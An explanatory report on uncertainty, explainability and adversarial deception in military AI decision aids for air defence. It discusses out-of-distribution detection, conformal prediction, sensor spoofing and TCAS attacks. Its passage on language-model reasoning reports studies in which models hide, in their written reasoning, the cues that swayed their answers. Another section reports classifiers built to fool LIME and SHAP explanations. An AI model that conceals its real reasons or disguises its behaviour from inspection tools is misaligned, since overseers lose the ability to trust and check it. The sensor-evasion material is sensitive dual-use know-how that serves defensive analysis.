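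Engineers often set a detector's cut-off so that a chosen share of familiar inputs, perhaps 95 percent, passes. If 1,000 familiar aircraft and 10 unfamiliar ones then appear, and the detector catches 8 of the 10, it raises 58 flags, of which 50 are false. A stricter cut-off catches more of the unfamiliar aircraft but adds more false flags. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) points out that the right cut-off for radar targets varies significantly with the number and type of unknown classes, but nobody knows these before a battle.

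The usual radar test does not capture the difficulty of detecting unknown targets well. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) trains a model on seven randomly chosen vehicle classes from MSTAR's ten and uses the other three as unknown targets. Detection of these three improved significantly when the model had more labelled examples of the known vehicles, but detection of unfamiliar images from other sources barely changed. The three held-out classes come from the same collection as the training images, so a real unknown target may differ from those images in more ways. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022) reports that an add-on module recognised unknown targets in visible and thermal images better than several earlier methods at different ranges. Engineers can attach the module to an existing classifier, so they would not have to replace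 the whole aid.

Nobody designed MSTAR's held-out vehicles to evade a detector, but an attacker who knows the detector can search for an input that gets the wrong label while its score stays on the familiar side of the cut-off. Energy scores are especially vulnerable, because an attack that pushes a wrong label's score very high also lowers the energy and makes the input look more familiar. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, the model labeled a manipulated image of a rocket launcher as a tank with 97 percent confidence. Cohen and colleagues cite 2017 work in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. A detector can still catch accidents and careless attackers, but the lack of an alert is weak evidence that an input is genuine.

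### Calibrated confidence and sets of labels

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Of all labels that a calibrated model gives with 80 percent confidence, 80 percent are correct. Engineers check this by grouping test examples by confidence and counting the correct labels in each group. If the model is overconfident, a common repair divides every score by a constant T, chosen to fit those examples. For two labels, the conversion becomes

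confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−score / T))

A score of 4 gives 98 percent confidence when T is 1 and 88 percent when T is 2. The repair takes very little computation and never changes which label ranks first, but it fits only the conditions of the examples used to choose T. If engineers had chosen T using images from the first sensor in the 2021 Air Force test, the program could still have been badly overconfident on images from the second. Hardening the model reduces overconfidence only a little. With three reflectors in the image, average confidence in wrong labels was 91 percent for Peng and colleagues' normal network and 81 percent for the network trained to resist reflectors.

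Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. Suppose engineers want 90 percent coverage and have 99 labelled examples that the model did not train on. For each example they calculate

s = 1 − probability the model gave to the correct label

They sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the aid keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For an object with probabilities of 0.55 for fighter, 0.30 for bomber, 0.10 for airliner and 0.05 for drone, the set is fighter and bomber.

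If the new object comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its s is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls among the lowest 90 at least 90 percent of the time. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, though a poor model produces larger sets.

The coverage guarantee fails when new objects differ from the calibration examples, and in contested airspace the opponent chooses many of the new objects. In the 2021 test, a wrong label with 90 percent confidence left at most 10 percent for the correct label, below the 15 percent needed to enter the set. If the program had used this cut-off and always been 90 percent confident, coverage would have dropped from 90 to about 25 percent.

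The guarantee is also an average across all objects. If 950 of 1,000 objects are airliners, the sets can cover 93 percent of the airliners and only 33 percent of the other 50 objects and still reach 90 percent overall. Engineers can fix this by calibrating each class separately, but they then need at least nine examples of a class for 90 percent coverage, and more for a stable cut-off. Those examples may be hard to get for an opponent's rarest aircraft. With fewer than nine, the aid has to include that class's label in every set.

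Several variants restore part of the guarantee. When engineers know how conditions have changed, they can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions, though this cannot help with an aircraft type that has no examples. Software can also adjust the cut-off during use, loosening it after each miss and tightening it after each success. Coverage then returns to the target in the long run, but only if the software is given the true identity soon after each case, and air defenders may never learn it.

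Against deliberate manipulation, engineers can combine conformal prediction with smoothing. They average each label's s over many noisy copies. A change of size r can then raise a value of q to at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ )

a limit that follows from a later result Cohen and colleagues describe. Suppose the probabilities in the example are such averages, with σ = 0.5. To cover changes up to 0.25, the cut-off rises from 0.85 to 0.94, and airliner joins fighter and bomber in the set. To cover changes up to 0.64, it rises to 0.99 and the set contains all four labels. The guarantee would hold, but the operator would learn nothing.

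### Refusing to answer

Designers also have to decide what the aid does with its doubt. One option is abstention, in which the aid refuses to give a label when its evidence is too weak or unfamiliar. A simple rule is to answer only if

(1 − confidence) × cost of an error < cost of a refusal

If an error is 20 times as harmful as a refusal, the aid should answer only when its confidence is above 95 percent. The right ratio depends on the label, since shooting at an airliner does more harm than sending fighters to look at one. Commanders should therefore set the ratios. The rule works only if the aid's confidence is calibrated.

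When a model abstains, a person has to spend time on the case. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed model abstained 12 percent of the time when it voted over 100 noisy copies of each picture, and 1 percent of the time with 10,000 copies. The extra computation delayed each answer.

An opponent can cause refusals on purpose, and it is easier to create doubt than to produce a chosen wrong label. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a change slightly smaller than R can split the vote almost evenly and make their model abstain at a high rate. Suppose an aid answers only when at least 60 percent of the copies agree. In the earlier example, the radius within which an attacker cannot force a refusal is

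0.5 × (Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.6)) = 0.5 × (1.28 − 0.25) = 0.51

compared with 0.64 for changing the label. A stricter agreement rule would reduce the chance of a wrong answer and shrink this radius further.

Suppose an aid handles 200 tracks an hour and normally refuses 2 percent of them, leaving four for the crew to examine. If an opponent pushes the refusal rate to 30 percent, the crew has 60 to examine, and at one minute each they occupy one person for the whole hour.

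When the model refuses to label a track because its confidence is too low, the aid should keep the track on the screen as unknown and rank it by position and speed. Otherwise, an opponent could hide an aircraft by lowering the model's confidence. The aid should also alert the crew to a sudden rise in refusals, which may mean an attack or new weather. A crew under pressure may prefer to lower the confidence threshold until the queue clears, but the aid would then show the low-confidence labels the threshold is meant to block.

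## Why recommendations are hard to check, and what explanations show

A crew can tell from a low confidence figure or a refusal that an aid's answer may be wrong, but not which evidence the answer is based on.

### Three sources of opacity

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Deep networks are too complicated to understand. Engineers can print every weight in one and still be unable to say why it labelled a radar return hostile, because the label comes from a very large number of small calculations, none of which corresponds to a reason a person would give.

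Evidence also gets lost between the stages of a decision aid, because each stage passes on only its result. An operator who sees "hostile, 0.6" can't tell whether the 0.6 came from a missing radio reply, an odd route or a blurred camera image. This would happen even if every stage followed rules anyone could read. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had access to both signals intelligence and open-source data. An analyst who sees only a conclusion drawn from both can't tell whether it rests on an intercepted message or on something anyone could have posted online.

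Secrecy can make even a simple model opaque. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Based on its documentation, she thinks people could understand the model if the company published it. An air force may face the same problem when a vendor withholds a model's weights and training data, and classification rules may stop an operator from seeing the intelligence behind a label. The air force may also lack access to the hardware. According to RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), civilian firms own much of the computing and telecommunications infrastructure that military command now depends on. A contract or a security clearance can remove this kind of opacity without new research.

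Keeping a model secret can make it harder for an opponent to evade. Rudin doubts this justification, arguing that people who try to game a well-designed credit score will have to become better borrowers. Her argument is weaker in air defence, because an attacker who slows down and climbs to resemble an airliner is still hostile, although easier to intercept. A force can still hide the model from the opponent while showing it to its own crews and testers.

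### Dividing a score among its inputs

When a model is too complicated to read, engineers often add software that estimates how much each input contributed to the output. This is feature attribution. One common method, LIME, makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write its objective as

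minimise over simple models g: L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, L measures how far g's outputs are from f's, π makes copies that resemble the original input count more, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. The weights in g become the explanation.

The result depends on how far the copies spread. Suppose a threat score is 10 for aircraft more than 60 kilometres away, rises by 4 points for each kilometre closer, and levels off at 90 at 40 kilometres. For an aircraft at 50 kilometres, copies within 5 kilometres of it give distance a weight of 4 points per kilometre, while copies spread evenly from 0 to 100 kilometres give it a weight of about 1.2. Both weights are correct for their range, but an operator who sees only one won't know which range it covers. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) warns that simple local models can disagree widely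 about a variable's importance even when there is only one variable.

Lundberg and Lee's own method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features, |S| is the number in the set and v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. In other words, the software reveals the features in every possible order and averages how much the output changes when it reveals feature i.

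Suppose an aid scores an aircraft on its speed, its heading toward an airfield and its failure to answer radio challenges. These are invented average scores for each combination of these factors.

| Known features | Average threat score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Speed | 16 |
| Heading | 24 |
| Silence | 30 |
| Speed and heading | 50 |
| Speed and silence | 36 |
| Heading and silence | 44 |
| All three | 70 |

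The contribution of speed is

1/3 × (16 − 10) + 1/6 × (50 − 24) + 1/6 × (36 − 30) + 1/3 × (70 − 44) = 16

The same calculation gives 24 for heading and 20 for silence. With speed's 16, these make up the 60 points between the average score of 10 and this aircraft's 70. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the contributions add up to the output, a missing feature contributes nothing, and a feature never gets a smaller share when its effect in the model grows. Even so, the single figure of 16 hides the fact that speed adds 6 points when the heading is unknown and 26 when it is known.

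The number of feature combinations also grows quickly, from 8 for three features to more than a billion for 30, so the software works from a sample of them. To represent an unknown feature, it usually substitutes values from other records as if the features were independent. But an aircraft's height and speed are related, so some of the resulting records describe aircraft that couldn't exist, such as an airliner at cruising height moving as slowly as a helicopter. The model's scores for these aircraft then become part of the explanation.

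### Explanations that misled

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited those unrealistic copies. They built classifiers that judged people purely by race or gender, then added a component that could distinguish real records from altered copies. Each classifier still used race or gender on the real records but switched to a harmless feature on the copies, which make up most of the explanation software's input.

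One of their datasets covered 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. LIME's explanations shifted importance from race to the harmless feature in every held-out case, and SHAP's did so in 84 percent. With two harmless features, SHAP's figure fell to 67 percent, because SHAP tends to spread importance over several features. Disguising the classifier against SHAP also changed some of its answers, so it agreed with the openly racist version in only 91 percent of real cases. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an inspector who runs both methods has a better chance of noticing the disguise.

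The attacker in this experiment supplies the model, so an air force that checks an aid only through its explanations could accept one that appears to rely on speed and heading but relies on something else. The experiment used tables of personal records, so its percentages don't carry over to radar data, but the weakness exists wherever software explains a model by testing it on inputs that look artificial. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt to block the attack.

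An opponent outside the supply chain may also be able to change explanations. For images, an explanation is often a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the label. Slack and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes to the image too small for people to see could alter this map arbitrarily.

Heat maps can mislead even when nobody has tampered with them, because they show which part of an image mattered but not how the model used it. Rudin shows two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Similarly, a map that highlights an aircraft's wing could accompany either "fighter" or "airliner".

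Explanation methods may be more useful to engineers looking for flaws than to operators. Rudin describes a medical network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient. She thinks even an ordinary explanation method would have exposed this. A heat map that highlighted the sand around a missile launcher would give engineers a similar clue, which they would have time to test.

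### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. For example, an aid might report that it labelled an aircraft hostile at 250 metres a second and would have labelled it unknown at 210, with everything else unchanged. The operator can use this without understanding the model. If the radar's speed measurement could be wrong by 50 metres a second, the label is unreliable.

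There are usually many such changes, and the smallest may not be the most useful. The label might also have changed if the aircraft had filed a flight plan, which the crew could check with a telephone call. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* therefore recommends offering several changes. The changed input also has to be realistic, because an impossible combination of height and speed gives the crew nothing to check.

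Counterfactual explanations work badly on images. The smallest change that alters an image's label is usually an adversarial input, which the 2017 paper calls "a counterfactual by a different name". An operator learns nothing from being told that a fighter would have been labeled an airliner if 900 pixels had been slightly darker. But a counterfactual shows an opponent how much to change the input and in which direction, so a force should protect these explanations as carefully as the model.

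### A language model's written reasoning

Language-model assistants can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It resembles an officer's account of how they reached a decision. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it describes the factors that actually produced the answer.

Researchers can't directly observe the factors that influence a model's answer, so they add a known one. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thought the answer was D. When the cue changed a model's answer, a second model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence, which required more than repeating the cue.

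DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, acknowledged the professor's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for its counterpart without that training. The rates for the other two reasoning models were 47 and 68 percent. The rates were much lower for some other cues. When a black square marked the suggested answer, the three reasoning models acknowledged it 17 to 35 percent of the time. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost none of the models acknowledged that this had changed their answer.

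These were artificial quiz questions, and models switch answers 1 to 5 percent of the time without any cue, so chance may explain a few of the unacknowledged switches. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions with no cues added. Reasoning models were again more faithful than others, though not entirely.

A larger test suggests that the rate varies widely among newer models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 questions with six types of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best. The type of hint mattered more than model size, which explained almost none of the difference. Models acknowledged 79.4 percent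 of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5 percent of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. A planted report that the aid had already identified a track as friendly would resemble the second type.

The percentages also depend on the judging method. Young got 69.7 percent with the main judge, a language model, and 82.6 percent on the same cases with a method that combined keyword searches with three other models. For one of the models being judged, the two results were 68.3 and 98.9 percent. An air force should therefore be wary of treating any single faithfulness score as a property of an aid.

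Operators may not see the full reasoning, since many products display only the final answer. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. One model mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. If the average rates held for recommendations swayed by a false report, a crew who read only the answers would usually see no mention of the report. The full reasoning is better evidence, but a crew with eight minutes may not have time to read it.

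Training may make the problem worse. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, as developers do when they train models toward answers that people prefer. GPT-4o favoured the responses that left out the cue's influence. This evidence is indirect because developers' own scoring models are private, but it suggests that rewarding an assistant for clear and confident explanations could make those explanations less faithful.

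### Models simple enough to read

Rudin instead proposes building models that people can read directly. She argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If the explanation is wrong one time in ten, users don't know which cases it gets wrong.

Her main example is a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences. It predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A program found the rules by minimising

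share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard, but the resulting model is short enough to fit on an index card.

A readable model also helps a person use information the software lacks. Suppose a controller learns that a friendly aircraft has a broken transponder. If the aid's rules are visible, she can see that the missing signal added 20 points to the threat score and subtract them. With a black box, she can't tell how much to subtract, or whether the software has already allowed for the fault.

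The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, which creates a tension between accuracy and readability. Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth, but her strongest evidence comes from data with a few meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. In her work on New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and she gained more by reading the models and correcting the data. In raw sensor data, a single pixel or radar sample means nothing by itself, and a short list of rules about pixels would probably recognise very little. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and claims only that engineers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

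Both positions can apply to different parts of one aid. Threat ranking uses speed, height, heading and radio replies, which are much like Rudin's columns, so engineers could write it as a short list of rules or points. Recognising an aircraft in a radar image probably still needs a deep network. A readable ranking stage would show the crew how much depends on the network's label, but not whether the label was right. The ranking stage would also be easier for an opponent to exploit if its rules leaked.

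Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should first have to report how accurately a readable model does the same job. An air force could put this requirement in its contracts at little cost, and would then know how much accuracy it gains by accepting an opaque model.

### When a good test record is not enough

Some people would rely on testing instead of explanations, because a test directly measures how often the aid is right, while an explanation can be persuasive and false. If 1,000 test cases drawn at random from the conditions of use produce no errors, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the error rate in those conditions is below 0.3 percent, which is a stronger claim than any heat map can support. This argument seems right for software that sorts routine maintenance reports.

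An opponent can choose the cases an aid faces, which breaks the assumption that they arrive at random. Suppose an aid always fails on one combination of angle, speed and background that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary flights. A random test of 1,000 flights has a 37 percent chance of missing it. An opponent who finds the combination can use it on every attack, which raises the failure rate on hostile aircraft from 0.1 to 100 percent, even though the test result is still accurate for ordinary flights. Feldman and colleagues predicted in 2019 that finding and exploiting such unobserved weaknesses would become a permanent part of military strategy.

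Test results also apply only to the version tested. *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by two Dutch officers, questions whether legal reviews of new weapons can deal with systems that adapt and may behave differently afterwards.

Explanations can help engineers decide what to test. If an attribution method suggests that a label depends on the background, engineers can check by photographing the same vehicle against ten other backgrounds. The explanation doesn't have to be reliable for this, because the test will show whether it was right. An operator looking at a live recommendation can't run that test, so the same explanation deserves less trust in that setting. It may even increase the operator's trust in a wrong answer.

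### Telling an attack from a malfunction

When an aid mislabels several aircraft in one afternoon, commanders need to know whether an opponent caused it. Unlike a missile strike on a radar, which leaves wreckage, an adversarial input may leave nothing except a wrong label, perhaps with high confidence. Fog or a new paint scheme may do the same, so if investigators can't see why the model chose the label, they can't tell from the output alone which of these was responsible.

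*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British Foreign Office, concludes that this ambiguity creates opportunities for miscalculation and mistrust between states. The researchers analysed five scenarios, which can show how misattribution might happen but not how often it would.

A calculation shows why mistrust matters so much. Suppose an attack would produce a cluster of errors 80 percent of the time, and ordinary causes would produce one 10 percent of the time. If commanders thought beforehand that there was a 5 percent chance of an attack, the cluster should raise their estimate to

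(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30 percent

If they began at 30 percent, as they might in a crisis, the same errors should raise it to 77 percent. The evidence is identical in both cases, so the conclusion depends largely on what the commanders already believed about the opponent. A model that showed why it erred could provide evidence that depended less on those beliefs.

There is reason to start with a low estimate. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) studied attacks meant to hide objects from US military AI and found that many were infeasible in practice because the attacker would need too much knowledge or an impractical way to deliver them. These obstacles may have shrunk since 2022. RAND finds that the spread of the technology is giving non-state groups access to adversarial AI, which also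 increases the number of possible attackers.

If commanders mistake an attack for a malfunction, engineers may spend days looking for a software fault while the opponent repeats the attack, and if they make the opposite mistake, they may retaliate against a state that did nothing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in a policy brief that discovering a real compromise could also make leaders doubt their other critical systems and escalate deliberately if they think war is imminent. RAND sees a particular danger where conventional and nuclear forces share command and communication systems, because an attack aimed at conventional forces could accidentally affect nuclear ones.

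The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability and that physical damage and casualties will continue to drive escalation. On this account, a few wrong labels would probably not start a war, but a wrong label that led a crew to shoot down an airliner could cause the kind of damage that does. The paper also accepts that speed and opacity leave more room for misperception.

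RAND recommends that governments share information about incidents with allies and set up communication channels with competitors, so that a state can ask about a suspected attack before it responds. Investigators within the military need more evidence than the label the aid assigned. Feldman and colleagues recommend that military systems record their inputs so that analysts can trace them to each recommendation. Investigators could then compare the inputs with another sensor's data or run them through a different model. This works only if the aid keeps the original measurements, because a log of labels and scores would record the error but not the evidence of its cause.

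## Deceiving sensors, and cross-checking them

An opponent can mislead an aid without tampering with its software, by changing how an object looks to a sensor or by transmitting a false signal. Comparing readings from several sensors can expose the deception, unless the opponent has fooled most of them in the same way.

### Tyres, silhouettes and striped trucks

In autumn 2023, satellite images showed tyres spread over the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 480 kilometres from Ukraine. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that Russia wanted to confuse missiles that compare an infrared picture of a target with stored images. Ukraine had begun using such missiles at about the time the tyres appeared. Ukrainian drones had also attacked the base many times, and some observers thought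 the tyres gave physical protection.

The article's headline presents this as confirmed by the US military. Its evidence is a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore was talking about computer vision in general, and she mentioned no test results or missiles that had missed.

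Russian forces also painted silhouettes of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, beside a real bomber, and an outline of a submarine appeared at a naval base. Unlike tyres, which could make software miss a real aircraft, a silhouette could make it detect one that isn't there. Photographs show the painted shapes, but their purpose is a plausible inference, and The War Zone cites no missile that hit a painted bomber.

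The evidence on trucks is similar. In June 2026, photographs showed Russian military trucks painted with zebra stripes, and later a truck with a swirling black-and-white pattern. At the time, Ukrainian drones were attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the stripes would certainly affect a detector that had not been trained on them. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas agreed, but expected each pattern to work only until developers retrained the software. Both were reasoning from how image classifiers work, and neither reported a test of Ukraine's drones. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, said only that both sides keep adapting.

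Other analysts doubt that the paint does much. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* reports that the paint may not affect thermal cameras and could make a truck easier for a person to spot. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian news report, quotes the Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, which expects the paint to have little effect once a truck is in a drone operator's sights.

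How well the stripes work depends largely on what the software does before the operator looks. RFE/RL describes a drone, the Hornet, that reportedly lets an operator choose an object that AI may have flagged and then flies the attack itself. If the stripes stop the software from flagging a truck, an operator watching several drones may never look at it, even though anyone who looked would notice the stripes. If the operator finds the truck without the software's help, the stripes have failed at that stage.

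Measuring the effect would require strike rates for painted and unpainted trucks on the same roads. According to Vesti.bg, the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. That could be a starting point, but the total alone can't show whether paint affected the strike rate.

### Altered objects in overhead images

Zhang and colleagues ran one of the few published tests under something like field conditions. They attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to about 120 metres. They had calculated the patches' patterns to distract three object detectors, using complete knowledge of all three.

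When the researchers added the patches to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. At low altitude, patches on the real Jeep stopped the detectors from locating it correctly, but they had no effect above about 30 metres, where the camera could no longer resolve the patterns. The researchers estimate that hiding a target from a distant surveillance aircraft would take a patch at least the size of a football field.

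The detectors were not well suited to the scene. None had a category for Jeeps, two were trained on images of towns and cities rather than desert, and one often misclassified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. This makes it harder to judge how the patches would perform against a better-suited detector.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate that a moving vehicle could not stay hidden for long. If a patch fools the detector in 99 percent of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the detector still gets one frame right every

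100 / 30 = 3.3 seconds

which would be enough to keep a track. The calculation assumes, as they acknowledge, that errors in different frames are unrelated. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that fools one will probably fool the next, and the real gaps could be much longer.

For radar images, they simulated a metal reflector about 30 centimetres wide. Their detector's score, from 0 to 100, measures both finding a vehicle and naming it correctly. Placing reflectors on the vehicles lowered the score from 57 to 32, while placing them at random in the scene had no effect. Retraining with reflectors in the images raised the score to 56. The researchers add that a bright spot on a radar image would attract attention anyway. Peng and colleagues recovered less of the lost performance against three reflectors, so the recovery here may not extend to heavier interference.

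### Are tailored attacks practical?

Zhang and colleagues argue from these tests that attacks tailored to a particular model endanger US military AI less than academic research implies. An opponent would need to know the model or build a good imitation of it. The attack would have to be physical, because someone who could alter the sensor data digitally would already be inside the defender's network and could do worse things there. It would also have to work from whatever distance and angle the defender chose. Simpler tricks often work better than these tailored attacks.

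A test on voice recordings supports the last point. Speaker-identification software was right 82 percent of the time on ordinary recordings and 70 percent on recordings altered by a tailored attack. Plain static reduced its accuracy to 56 percent, and a loss of recording quality too slight for a listener to notice reduced it to 32 percent. The comparison favors the simple methods because the tailored attack was built to corrupt transcriptions, not to disguise the speaker. Against transcription software, the tailored attack could succeed every time when the researchers fed the recording directly to the software, but it failed when they played the recording aloud and sent it by radio.

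The argument about knowledge is weaker, partly because of the study's own results. The researchers trained a small image classifier that was right 73 percent of the time. An attacker with an exact copy reduced its accuracy to 8 percent, and one with different training data and the wrong guess about the network's design still reduced it to 18 percent. Not knowing the model therefore weakened the attack by only 10 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the photographs may have been so uniform that any two models trained on them would be alike, and an opponent might find it much harder to collect suitable images of military equipment.

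*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also warns that academic attacks may fail in real operations. It describes ordinary cyber attacks on a system's AI component as often more practical, if the attacker has access. Zhang and colleagues left digital attacks out of their assessment.

The tyres, silhouettes and stripes fit the claim that opponents will choose cheap methods. Putting tyres on a bomber doesn't require a copy of a missile's software. But the study's conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because if ordinary paint can make a truck look unlike anything in a detector's training data, the detector can miss it without a tailored attack. Defenders can reasonably spend less on countering tailored attacks because they are difficult, but that difficulty is a poor reason to trust a detector.

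The field cases also show where the practical limits may be looser than the study suggests. Its most demanding scenario places the sensor 250 kilometres away, but an attack drone flies toward its target until the pattern fills much of the picture. According to the study, a mobile vehicle could not feasibly carry a patch in its camouflage paint, yet Russian crews have painted whole trucks with stripes. Those stripes are not calculated patches, and nobody has shown that they work, but they do show that a vehicle can carry a large pattern. Airfields have room for even larger ones. A Tu-95's wings span about 50 metres, so a full-sized silhouette of the aircraft approaches the size of the patch the researchers thought impractical.

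Zhang and colleagues left decoys for later work, so their findings do not apply to the painted bombers or to false targets more generally.

### False aircraft on the radio

Many aircraft broadcast their identity and position through a system called ADS-B. *Advances in UAV Avionics Systems Architecture, Classification and Integration* (2025) notes that these messages have no authentication, so receivers can't verify who sent them. A false broadcast can therefore make a nonexistent aircraft appear on the display of a drone or a ground station. Interference can also remove a real aircraft from the display by making its messages unreadable. A decision aid that accepts the broadcasts without checking them will rank the false aircraft along with the real ones.

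The airliner collision-avoidance system TCAS is harder to fool because it measures distance for itself. It queries nearby aircraft by radio and uses the time each reply takes to calculate that aircraft's distance. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS warns the pilots. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". TCAS follows fixed rules and contains no learned model.

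*On a Collision Course*, by Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), reports the first working radio attacks on certified TCAS equipment. Earlier attempts had failed because the false replies arrived too late; in one, the delay would have placed the false aircraft about 900 kilometres away. Using commercially available hardware from up to 4.2 kilometres away, Longo and colleagues could make a false aircraft appear wherever they chose. In 200 trials with a stationary false aircraft, the first warning came within 10 seconds and the resolution advisory within 20.

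They estimate that an airliner at a typical cruising speed of 950 kilometres an hour would cross those 4.2 kilometres in 16 seconds, long enough for a false advisory about 80 percent of the time. But airliners usually reach such speeds around 10 kilometres up, which would be out of range of a transmitter on the ground.

The attacks were also easier in the laboratory than they would be in real airspace. The equipment stood in a shielded enclosure with no other device on the frequency. In flight, an attacker would have to cope with other aircraft's signals, transmit with enough power and know the target's position precisely. In its advisory *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA judges the attacks unlikely outside a laboratory and knows of no real case. It also states that no mitigation exists for the false aircraft. Newer equipment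 fully fixes the flaw behind a separate attack, which switches off resolution advisories.

A false advisory can do harm if pilots obey it. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) simulated attacks that trigger false advisories. Longo and colleagues summarise the results as a theoretical success rate of 44 to 79 percent, with aircraft moving an average of 180 metres from their assigned height.

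False advisories have also occurred outside the laboratory, apparently by accident. In a letter, House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) describe ten of them near Washington's Reagan National Airport in the first week of March 2025, along with three abandoned landings. According to the letter, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traced the alerts to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service was operating. *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the interference affected at least a dozen flights.

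Even in peacetime, agencies of the same government disagreed about what had happened. FlightGlobal reports that the acting head of the FAA confirmed a senator's account that the Navy and the Secret Service had been testing the equipment and that the Navy had used the same frequency band as TCAS. Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the Secret Service denied testing any such equipment that day. A crew in contested airspace would have much less chance of learning quickly whether a false aircraft came from an enemy or from its own side's jammer.

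### Limiting what one source can do

An aid can reduce the effect of a false report by combining it with other evidence. Bayesian fusion does this with odds. The software starts with the odds that an aircraft is hostile and multiplies them by a ratio from each source:

new odds = prior odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃

Each ratio is the chance of getting that report from a hostile aircraft divided by the chance of getting it from any other aircraft. Suppose the prior odds of hostile are 1 to 4, and radar, a camera and a radio receiver each favour hostile by 4 to 1. The new odds are

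1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

or 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or 94 percent.

Now suppose the opponent deceives the camera, which reports 1 to 100 instead. The odds fall to 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 1/100 = 0.04, and the probability to 4 percent. The camera's extreme report outweighs the other two sensors, which still favour hostile. An overconfident classifier can easily produce such a report.

Designers can prevent this by capping each source's influence. If each ratio is capped at 4 to 1 in either direction, the camera's report counts as 1/4, the odds come to 1 and the probability is 50 percent. The crew can see from that figure that the sources conflict and that someone should check, though they can't identify the aircraft from it. The table gives the percentage probability that the aircraft is hostile in this case and a few others with the same prior odds.

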